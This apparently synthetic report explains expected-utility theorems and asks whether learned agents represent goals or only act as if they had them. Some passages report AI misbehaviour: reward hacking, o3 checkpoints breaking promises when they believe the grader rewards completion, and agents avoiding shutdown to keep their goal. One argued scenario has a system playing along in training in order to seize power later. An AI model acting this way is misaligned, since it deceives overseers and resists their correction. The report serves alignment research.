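# Expected-utility behaviour and represented goals in learned agents

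## Acting as if one had a goal, and having one

Expected utility theory describes how to choose when the results of one's choices are uncertain. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks actions by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Philosophers and economists developed the theory with humans in mind. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also apply it to learned agents, which are systems whose way of choosing actions comes from training rather than from hand-written rules.

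An agent's choices can fit expected-utility theory perfectly even if nothing inside the agent represents an outcome it is trying to reach. Another agent can make the same choices by predicting the result of each action and picking the action with the best predicted result. People say both agents "have a goal". But the claim that an agent acts as if it had a goal needs different evidence from the claim that it represents one, and the two claims support different expectations about what the agent will do next.

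### Utility, policy, reward and training

The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_a(o)$ is the probability that outcome $o$ follows if the agent does $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the theory recommends taking it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker ranks them exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 and the recommendation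 flips.

Most contemporary decision theorists treat utility as a measure of preference, so the outcome with the higher utility is the one the agent prefers, and utility need not be money or pleasure. A utility function summarises an agent's preferences without specifying what produces them. Economists sometimes use the theory this way, to predict choices even though it may misdescribe the psychology behind them. An as-if maximiser is an agent whose choices fit the maximisation of some expected utility, whatever produces those choices. The phrase echoes the classic theorems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) summarises them as showing that an agent whose preferences meet four axioms behaves "as if" it maximised the expectation of a utility function.

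In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, a policy is the rule, however implemented, that gives an agent's action in each situation, or the probability of each action. A reward is a number that scores what the agent has just done, and training uses rewards to adjust the policy so that better-scoring actions become more likely. For instance, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes with a reward of +1 for reaching a particular coloured shape and −0.1 for every other step.

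Reward and utility are different, though easily confused. Reward is part of the training process and changes the agent, while utility is a number assigned to outcomes to explain the agent's choices. A system trained with rewards may contain nothing that represents reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models, which can keep taking actions that earn high reward without any internal concept of reward.

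### Three controllers in one maze

A T-shaped maze has cheese in its left arm, worth 1 to the runner, and water in its right arm, worth 0.5. Three different controllers could steer the runner, and all three always turn left.

Controller A is a lookup table whose single entry is to go left at the junction. Controller B stores a number for each turn, 1 for left and 0.5 for right, and takes the turn with the larger number. These numbers are cached values, meaning action scores learned from past reward, with no record of the outcome each action leads to. Controller C stores the predictions "left gives cheese" and "right gives water" and, separately, what cheese and water are worth. At the junction, it uses the predictions to compare what the two outcomes are worth, and goes left.

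Training could produce any of them. A needs only a rule that strengthens the link between the junction and a left turn whenever that turn is rewarded, which is roughly what the psychologist Edward Thorndike called the Law of Effect in 1911. For B, suppose the number for "left" starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the latest reward after each visit. If the reward is always 1, the number goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1. This calculation uses only the size of the reward, not the fact that it was cheese. C has more to learn, because it must track both which food is in which arm and how much each food is worth.

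Neuroscientists who study choice in animals make a similar distinction. According to Daw's *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, a rat's truly goal-directed pressing of a lever for cheese should reflect the knowledge that pressing the lever produces cheese and that cheese is something the rat wants. A stored policy (controller A) or table of action values (controller B) contains neither piece of knowledge. Daw writes that such stores "simply summarize net value or preferred actions".

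Suppose the utility function is $U(\text{cheese}) = 1$, $U(\text{water}) = 0.5$, and each arm always delivers its contents. Then $EU(\text{left}) = 1$ and $EU(\text{right}) = 0.5$, so going left maximises expected utility. This description is correct for all three controllers, and an observer could use it to predict every turn. Yet only C uses outcomes to choose. B is easy to misread because its two stored numbers equal the two expected utilities, but no step in its choice involves cheese or water. A does not compare anything. The three can behave differently when circumstances change. If an illness outside the maze puts the animal off cheese, C can turn right on the next run, while A and B keep turning left until further training corrects them. Psychologists' outcome devaluation test is based on this difference.

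### Three questions about a goal

Someone who asks whether an agent has a goal may be asking whether some utility function fits its behaviour. They may instead be asking whether the agent represents a goal, meaning that it has an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps select actions because the agent predicts they will bring that outcome about. Or they may assume the agent has a goal and want to know what it is.

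Fit is the easiest of these to establish, and all three controllers have it. Only C has a represented goal. It chooses by combining a prediction of each action's outcome with a valuation of that outcome, which is about the simplest form of means-ends reasoning.

Controller A's choices fit a utility function, though it does not represent outcomes. The reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent predicts what each arm will give and chooses on that basis, but prefers cheese to water, water to nuts, and nuts to cheese. No assignment of utilities to the three outcomes will fit its choices, even though it represents those outcomes and acts on them.

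Brown and Young's maze experiments show that an agent's choices can closely fit a utility function without settling whether the agent represents one. They trained 108 agents, each to reach one object or to reach one object and later another, and then placed them in mazes containing two objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training. They used some of each agent's choices to fit a score for each object, assuming that the larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably the agent chooses the higher-scoring object. The scores then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent about unfamiliar objects. These scores are very nearly a utility function, but Brown and Young computed them from choices alone, so the result is compatible with networks that work like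 A, B or C.

Writers use the same words for different claims about goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, treats a "motivation" as a model of a system's input-output behaviour, without claiming that anything shaped like a motivation exists inside the system. Højmark and colleagues call a policy "reward-seeking" only to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and its beliefs about that grader guide what it does. A system could therefore count as seeking reward in the essay's sense but not in theirs.

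Even if inspecting a controller's internals establishes that it predicts outcomes and chooses between them, its goal might be to reach the left arm of the maze, whether or not there is cheese there. While the cheese stays on the left, a controller that seeks cheese and one that seeks the left arm make the same turns and collect the same rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations in the training. More training in the same situations will not favour one goal over the other.

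In an experiment that *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper-right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents ignored it and went competently to the corner. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skill in new situations but pursues something other than what its training was meant to instil. The behaviour shows that the cheese did not steer these agents, but it does not settle whether they represented the corner as a destination or had only learned a habit of moving up and to the right. We can therefore know which goal an agent acts as if it had well before we know whether it represents a goal at all.

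Mistaken beliefs also make it harder to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. If we swap the two predictions inside C, so that it expects cheese on the right, it will turn right and find water. An observer who assumed that C knew the maze would conclude that it preferred water. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty for language models moving around a grid, where an agent that fails to arrive may still be acting sensibly on a poor internal picture of where things are.

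### Why alignment researchers ask

Developers who want an AI system to act as they intend cannot train or test it in every situation it will meet. They have to predict what it will do in the others, and one thing they can base predictions on is its goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah compares two players of noughts and crosses, one that searches through possible continuations for the best move and one that looks its move up in a table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first player still plays perfectly because it searches using the current rules, while the second keeps making the moves in its table and loses to almost anyone. For Shah, the point of saying that an agent pursues a goal is to predict what it will do in circumstances like these.

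One such prediction worries safety researchers in particular. An agent that represents an outcome, and can work out that being switched off would prevent it, has a reason to avoid being switched off. Shah quotes a version of this argument: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." There is no such reason to expect a table of coffee-fetching moves to avoid being switched off, even if it fetches coffee well.

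Which goal a system has can matter as much as whether it has one. A language model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

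The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Over the run, the model's honesty on this task came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The method does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some further aim, and the two might act quite differently without a grader.

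*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay on AI motivations, discusses that last possibility. Its example is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. A system that seeks reward would do this in training, as would a system that plays along to gain influence later for some long-term aim, or a patchwork of narrow drives that happened to suit the training tasks. After deployment, according to the follow-up, the reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, the system with the long-term aim would often try to take power, and the patchwork would be unlikely to pursue very novel strategies with much competence. This is an argument about what training selects for, not an experimental result. It also describes systems that behave optimally for their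 training, and the original essay acknowledges that current language models are some way from that.

A system might pass a behavioural test because passing serves the wrong goal it has, or fail the test despite having the intended goal because it lacks the ability. For both reasons, Arghal and colleagues examine the network's internal activity as well as scoring its moves.

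## What the expected-utility theorems prove

A utility of 1 for cheese and 0.5 for water fits the choices of all three maze controllers, but so would 0.9 or 0.01 for water. If a controller always turns towards the cheese, its choices show only that it ranks cheese above water. To find out how much higher it ranks cheese, an observer needs to see it choose between gambles. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns of choice between gambles are consistent with maximising expected utility, and to what extent those choices determine the utilities.

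### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and a sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. Write $L \succsim M$ if the agent prefers $L$ to $M$ or is indifferent between them, $L \succ M$ if it strictly prefers $L$, and $L \sim M$ if it is indifferent. The mixture $pL + (1-p)N$ yields lottery $L$ with probability $p$ and lottery $N$ otherwise. In its usual modern form, the theorem has four axioms:

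1. Completeness: for any $L$ and $M$, either $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$, or both.
2. Transitivity: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
3. Continuity: if $L \succ M \succ N$, then for some $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $M \sim pL + (1-p)N$.
4. Independence: for any $N$ and any $p$ above 0 and up to 1, $L \succsim M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would refuse even a tiny chance of them in exchange for some improvement. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how the agent ranks them. People often violate this axiom. Many prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option,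 so this switch violates independence. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that people reliably violate independence, and work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic as evidence that they habitually violate transitivity too.

For an agent that does satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that

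$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_o L(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_o M(o)\,u(o),$$

where $L(o)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $o$. The converse also holds: any agent whose preferences fit this formula satisfies all four axioms.

The numbers come from a calibration. Suppose a runner likes cheese best and getting nothing least, and set $u(\text{cheese}) = 1$ and $u(\text{nothing}) = 0$. Offer it water for certain against a chance $p$ of cheese, otherwise nothing, and vary $p$. By continuity there is a value of $p$ at which it is indifferent. If that value is 50%, then

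$$u(\text{water}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

Suppose the runner is also indifferent between nuts for certain and an 80% chance of cheese, so that $u(\text{nuts}) = 0.8$. The utilities of water and nuts now determine choices the runner has not yet faced. One is the choice between water and a 50% chance of nuts, otherwise nothing. Independence allows us to replace the nuts with an 80% chance of cheese, which leaves a 40% chance of cheese overall. Water is as good as a 50% chance of cheese, so the runner must prefer the water. The core of the proof is that any lottery reduces in this way to a single overall chance of cheese, which is the lottery's expected utility.

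The choice of 1 and 0 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If $u$ represents the preferences, so does $u' = au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, and no other function does. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive affine transformation. The zero and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary in the same way. With $a = 10$ and $b = 20$, cheese becomes 30, water 25 and nothing 20, and an even chance of cheese or nothing is still exactly as good as water. The original 1 and 0.5 therefore don't mean that the runner likes cheese twice as much as water. The ratio between differences does stay fixed, so the step from nothing to water is as large as the step from water to cheese on either scale. Squaring the original utilities would preserve their order but lower water to 0.25, below the gamble's expected utility of 0.5, so the squared utilities would wrongly imply that the runner prefers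 the gamble.

The conclusion is only that some utility function reproduces the preferences. Neither the axioms nor the conclusion refers to what produces the agent's choices. If a version of controller C could evaluate gambles, a network trained to copy all of its choices would satisfy the axioms with the same utilities, whether or not the network predicted outcomes.

Applying the theorem to a real agent also requires an assumption about unseen behaviour, because the axioms cover every pair of lotteries and an observer sees only finitely many choices. Whether the other choices would follow the same pattern is an empirical question, as it was when Brown and Young tested their fitted scores on held-out pairs of objects. The theorem also does not show that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments try to show this separately, by describing how an agent with certain preferences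 that violate the axioms would pay repeatedly to end up where it started.

### Savage's theorem

Most choices don't come with known probabilities, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. For example, a runner may have to bet, without being told the odds, on whether a light above the junction will come on. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed how to recover both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

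Savage begins with states, which are the ways the world might be, and consequences, which are what the agent might get. An event is a set of states. An act is a function that gives a consequence for each state, such as "cheese if the light comes on, nothing otherwise". Savage assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive preference ordering over acts. He also assumes the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states do not affect which act the agent prefers. Another axiom requires that if the agent prefers cheese to water, replacing water with cheese in any event makes an act better, unless the agent treats that event as impossible. A third requires that the agent's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize. The remaining axioms are more technical, and one of them ensures that the states can be divided as finely as the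 proof needs.

From these axioms Savage derived exactly one probability function $p$, and a utility function $u$ that is again unique up to positive affine transformation, such that for any acts $f$ and $g$ with finitely many consequences

$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_E p(E)\,u(f_E) \;\geq\; \sum_E p(E)\,u(g_E).$$

Here the events $E$ divide up the states so that each act has a single consequence, $f_E$ or $g_E$, throughout each event.

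The probabilities come from the runner's choices between bets. If it is indifferent between cheese-if-light and cheese-if-dark, light and dark each get probability 0.5. Other probabilities can be measured using ten events, exactly one of which must happen, that the runner is equally willing to bet on. Each has probability 0.1, so if the runner is indifferent between betting on some other event and betting that one of six of these will happen, that other event has probability 0.6. This method assumes that cheese is worth as much to the runner in the light as in the dark. Otherwise, its bets would reflect how much it wants cheese in each condition as well as how likely it thinks each condition is.

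### What a utility of 0.5 measures

Economists and philosophers have disagreed about what such numbers stand for. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes two positions. Behaviourists hold that preferences, beliefs and utilities merely redescribe what people do, so "water has utility 0.5" is shorthand for facts such as the runner's indifference between water and an even chance of cheese. Mentalists hold that these are real features of the agent, with the same standing as electrons in physics. On their view, the number measures how strongly the runner wants water, and this desire helps to cause the indifference.

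The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict behaviourism in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that only choices can test an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that the second claim does not follow from the first. Archaeologists work from pots and other remains, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept that choices are the only evidence for a theory of choice and still think the theory is about mental states.

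They also argue that the difference matters in practice, with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, a polite dinner guest takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small are left, the guest takes the small one. No fixed ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may have preferences that depend on context, so that a medium apple counts as a different option when it is the largest on offer than when it is beside a larger one. Or the guest may be following a rule of politeness. Both hypotheses fit the choices made so far, but they attribute different internal processes to the guest and may lead to different predictions for other occasions or for what the guest would say if asked.

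Their positive case for mentalism is that scientists provisionally accept the entities their best theories posit, unless they have independent reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decision-making posit preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept those too. This is a reasonable argument for believing in mental states of some kind, but it gives less support to expected utility. According to Meacham and Weisberg, psychologists have largely replaced expected-utility theory with rivals, such as cumulative prospect theory, that predict human choices more accurately. A mentalist who follows the best theory would then have to accept the quantities those rivals posit.

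It is also hard to say what makes a state mental. Dietrich and List rely on a modest form of functionalism, on which playing the role of a belief or a preference is at least a sign of being one. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to them, contends that functionalist hypotheses collapse into hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, their mentalism would be much closer to behaviourism than it looks. Which of the maze controllers have a state that plays the role depends largely on how finely one describes the role. All three have something that "makes the runner go for cheese", but only C has something that "combines with a prediction that left leads to cheese".

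Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for describing how agents choose, but argues that normative work, which concerns how they should choose, requires the behaviourist one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends a behavioural reading of preference even for everyday explanations of what people do.

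If utility measures what a person wants, advising them to satisfy the axioms is not the same as advising them to maximise expected utility. In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking the whisky in front of him, but prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, because a different, more puritanical utility function fits them. If his utilities are instead defined by his preferences, telling him to maximise expected utility adds nothing to telling him to satisfy the axioms.

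### From "representable" to "really has"

Meacham and Weisberg's main point is that a representation theorem gives no reason, by itself, to think that the representation describes the agent's actual state of mind. For example, a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. In a second example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers and carries out the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still yields his old probabilities and utilities because it takes only preferences as input.

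The theorem does not rule out such a mismatch between an agent's mind and its preferences. Ruling it out requires an extra premise about psychology, which Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, call Representation Accuracy: if a unique pair of probability and utility functions represents an agent's preferences, that pair describes the agent's real degrees of belief and utilities. They ask what could justify it. As an empirical claim, it has no support, because human preferences violate the axioms and psychologists have no evidence about the minds of people whose preferences would satisfy them. As a definition of "belief" and "utility", it is true by definition but uninformative, since every agent that satisfies the axioms then automatically maximises expected utility, whatever goes on inside it.

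The uniqueness of Savage's probabilities might seem to help. But $p$ is unique only if one assumes that the agent combines beliefs with utilities by taking an expectation. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed in 2000 what happens without that assumption. His construction replaces each probability with a new number,

$$b(E) = 9\,p(E) + 1,$$

so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. These numbers break the laws of probability: light and dark, at 0.5 each, become 5.5 each, and the two add up to 11 although together they are certain. Now change the decision rule as well, and score an act by

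$$V(f) = \sum_E \big(b(E)\,u(f_E) - u(f_E)\big).$$

Substituting for $b$ cancels the extra terms and leaves $V(f) = 9 \sum_E p(E)\,u(f_E)$. Every act scores nine times its expected utility, so $V$ ranks acts in the same order as expected utility. Cheese-if-light scores $5.5 \times 1 - 1 = 4.5$ and water for certain scores $10 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = 4.5$, so the runner is still indifferent. Preferences alone cannot show whether the runner has probabilistic beliefs and maximises expected utility, or has non-probabilistic beliefs and maximises $V$.

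A natural response is that $p$ and $b$ are one state of mind in two notations. Zynda develops this into the view that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those that all the fitting representations share, and he concludes that these amount to an ordering of events from less to more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because it lets us say that an agent thinks one event more likely than another, but not much more likely. Yet the size of the difference seems to explain why some choices are easier than others. Nobody needs to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney as the alien might take a moment.

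*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft, accepts that $p$ and $b$ can be two notations for the same beliefs, but does not reduce belief to an ordering. It compares belief with length. Rods of 2 and 3 metres, laid end to end, measure 5 metres. If we recorded each length $m$ as $10^m$ instead, we would multiply 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000, which stands for the same 5 metres. Adding metres is still meaningful even though the second scale uses multiplication. In the same way, $b$ with its altered rule can carry all the information that $p$ carries with the standard one, including how much more likely one event is than another. On this account, Zynda's example is no problem for a realist, because both notations describe the same mind.

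The problem is that other packages also fit the preferences but do describe a different mind. In one, the runner's confidence in an event is the square root of $p$, so it is about 71% confident that the light will come on. It is also cautious, and squares its confidence before weighing a prize. The squaring cancels the square root, so the prize gets a weight of 0.5. This caution is an attitude to risk that the standard model does not include.

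State-dependent utility raises a harder problem. Suppose the runner thinks the light 80% likely to come on, but food matters four times as much to it in the dark. Multiply every utility by 0.625 in the light and by 2.5 in the dark. Cheese-if-light is then worth $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$. Water for certain is worth $0.8 \times 0.3125 + 0.2 \times 1.25 = 0.5$, so the runner is indifferent again. The match extends to every act, because $0.8 \times 0.625$ and $0.2 \times 2.5$ both equal the original probability of 0.5. In general, any probability function $q$ that gives a positive value to every state $p$ considers possible will fit the same preferences, provided that the utility of consequence $x$ in state $s$ is

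$$v(x,s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x).$$

An observer who infers a probability of 0.5 from this runner's bets is wrong about what it expects. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* explains why a change of notation cannot remove the discrepancy. Cheese has a single utility of 1 in the standard model, and no rule for converting utilities can turn that 1 into both 0.625 and 2.5. Savage's axioms allow this agent because it prefers cheese to water in both the light and the dark, and only the strength of that preference varies. They exclude agents whose preference reverses in the dark.

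The realist's best reply is that we should believe the simplest or most explanatory of the packages that fit, as scientists do elsewhere. This reply is strong against the state-dependent runner. We would need an independent reason to think that the runner's appetite increases fourfold in the dark and that its beliefs are adjusted to hide the increase exactly. Without one, the standard account is more plausible, though it might not be if the runner also ate much faster in the dark. The reply is less useful against Zynda's construction. The standard formula is easier to write, but metres are also easier to use than powers of ten, and nobody concludes from this that rods really have lengths in metres.

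Simplicity also does little to show that an agent has beliefs and desires. All of these packages include some confidence in events and some valuation of outcomes, so choosing the simplest one presupposes that the runner has both. Controller B's cached values explain every turn it makes in its one maze without assuming beliefs or desires. When several explanations fit an agent's choices, Dietrich and List recommend collecting other kinds of evidence, including choices in new situations, psychological data and verbal reports.

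## Whether every behaviour maximises some utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, and Savage from its preferences between acts. Someone studying a learned agent usually starts with only the situations it met and what it did in them. If we allow any utility function, including one that refers to the agent's own actions, some function will fit whatever it did.

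In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah uses this fact against a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, an agent much more intelligent than us will correct any inconsistency in its choices that we could notice. It will therefore look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, and expected-utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah accepts that such an agent will look like a maximiser, but denies that we can infer from this what it will do.

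### A utility function for a twitching robot

Let a history $h$ be a full record of a run, including the agent's own actions. For any policy $\pi$, define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is one that } \pi \text{ would take at that point,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets utility 1 however the world turns out, so its expected utility is 1 under any probabilities. No other policy can do better, so every policy maximises the expectation of some utility function.

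Suppose a robot only twitches, and its motor is wired to twitch left, then right, then right again. The utility function gives 1 to histories with those twitches and 0 to histories in which the robot lies still or rolls off to find a charger. It also gives 1 to a history in which someone switches the robot off after the second twitch, since the robot had followed its policy until then. A robot maximising this function therefore has no reason to protect itself. It would have one if its utility function instead rewarded twitching as many times as possible.

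Shah's own version awards a point for each step that matches the policy. If the robot's third action is to unplug itself, following the policy earns three points, but skipping that action and then carrying on could earn more. Scoring the whole history at once is a small change that avoids this problem.

Shah's other premise is that some behaviour is not goal-directed. The examples are the twitching robot, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly drawn actions, one for each history. Shah relies on intuition and offers no formal definition of goal-directedness, but few people would say that any of these agents is trying to achieve something. If every policy maximises some utility and some policies are not goal-directed, then maximising some utility does not show that an agent has a goal.

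Shah argues that one of these agents could still be intelligent. It might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately, and from which we could read off how to bring about various outcomes, but ignore that part when it acts. In this report's terms, such an agent has a world model but no represented goal. Shah agrees that nobody would build it, but that follows from facts about the people who build agents, not from the theorems. Shah also reasons from an agent's internals, expecting an agent that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it to be goal-directed most of the time. A function that an agent can store explicitly has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour.

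Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content despite this construction. Their axioms mostly concern lotteries, and an observer who watches a single history in a predictable world never sees the agent choose between lotteries. The observer can check only whether the agent's preferences are transitive, and ranking the history that happened above all the others satisfies that automatically. The theorem constrains behaviour more when outcomes are things, such as cheese, that can appear in many different choices.

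### Restricting the utility function

The obvious remedy is to allow fewer utility functions. We first have to exclude the constant function, which gives everything the same utility and so makes every policy optimal. The restrictions below achieve little unless we also require the agent's behaviour to be strictly better than the alternatives.

Suppose first that utility may depend only on the final state, not on the actions that led there. This excludes a robot whose twitches change nothing else, because all its options end in the same state. It also excludes some behaviour of controller A, the lookup table that always turns left. If we swap the cheese and the water on half the runs, A takes cheese over water on some runs and water over cheese on others, so no strict ranking of the two fits. But in the original maze the cheese is always on the left, so a utility of 1 for cheese and 0.5 for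 water still fits. If the description of the state includes the runner's position, a utility of 1 for being in the left arm fits A wherever the cheese and water are.

Controller B, which stores a score for each turn, can pass even the test with the swapped foods if it keeps separate scores for each visible arrangement of the food. After enough training on both arrangements, it will always go to the cheese, still without predicting what it will find.

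Restricting utility functions to momentary states also excludes too much. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started, with less money, but as Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, they may have wanted to go to Paris for a bit. Shah argues more generally that such functions leave out things we care about, and sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would take that form.

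Another proposal is to admit only utility functions with short descriptions. This excludes Shah's random table. A table of 1,000 random two-way choices takes about 1,000 bits to write down, and a much shorter utility function could not normally single it out, because the table could then be worked out from that function and a short description of the world. But a simple policy always has a simple utility function, "1 for following this policy", which is only slightly longer than the policy itself. The proposal therefore still admits A, whose policy is simply "turn left", and the agent that favours the letter "A".

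Ronny Fernandez, in a comment on Shah's post, proposes calling a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. The best way might be the quickest. For example, asking which move would win is a quicker way to predict a chess program than working through its code on paper. Or the best way might be the shortest. A program that predicts the robot by printing "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the twitch whose consequences score 1, and the longer program is no more accurate. We also have to know what the robot will do before we can write down its utility function, so the function doesn't help us predict its behaviour.

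This explains well why the robot seems aimless and the chess program does not. In the T-maze, though, it does not distinguish the three controllers, because "always left" is the shortest accurate description of each, even C, which chooses by predicting outcomes. In a large collection of mazes with the cheese in different places, "goes to the cheese" would become the better description of C, but it would describe equally well a version of B with enough stored scores to make the same moves. Shah had a different worry, that the test depends on the observer. For many people, the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something, but that does not give them reason to fear that it will take over the world.

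A utility function rules out more behaviour if we fix it before watching the agent, because any behaviour that is not optimal for that function then fails the test. For example, if we set the value of cheese at 1 and water at 0.5, a robot that twitches at the junction fails. A and B pass in their one maze, where turning left is optimal. They can fail if we move the cheese or put the animal off it, but that is because the situation has changed, since the function is still the same. Brown and Young's held-out pairs of objects were a test of this kind.

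### What a Markov reward cannot express

The standard restriction in reinforcement learning is that the agent maximises the expected sum of Markov rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that such rewards cannot capture every task, although many researchers have assumed that they can capture any goal.

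Their result concerns tasks of three kinds: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal and every other policy is strictly worse. In one of their examples there are two states with two actions each, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that the agent visits both states whatever it does. If it takes action $a$ in the first and $b$ in the second, its total is

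$$V_{ab} = r_1(a) + r_2(b).$$

Adding up the totals gives

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

If the two acceptable policies, 12 and 21, both score $M$, then the scores of the two unacceptable ones add up to $2M$, so they cannot both be less than $M$. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal as well. Similarly, when the task is to always move in the same direction in a grid, no Markov reward can make the four straight-line policies strictly better than all others.

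Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Later, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gave exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express a task that involves multiple objectives, attitudes to risk or "modal" requirements.

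Restricting rewards to Markov ones doesn't rule out "turn left at the junction", since a reward of 1 for that turn makes it optimal. The same method works for any single policy whose action depends only on the current state. The paper's minor exception is that no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The restriction does exclude some behaviour that depends on the past. If the state doesn't record the last twitch, a robot that alternates left and right twitches can never do strictly better than one that repeats whichever twitch gets more reward. If we add the last twitch to the state, a Markov reward can favour alternation.

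A more promising result in the same paper is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Requiring one function to fit an agent across many environments therefore rules out some behaviour. This requirement still tests only what the agent does, and a controller of type B with enough scores could meet it.

### The argument from coherence

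The coherence argument is meant to show that capable agents will become expected-utility maximisers. Its first premise is that an agent we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Its second premise is that sufficiently capable agents will not do that. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent sufficiently capable agents as maximising expected utility.

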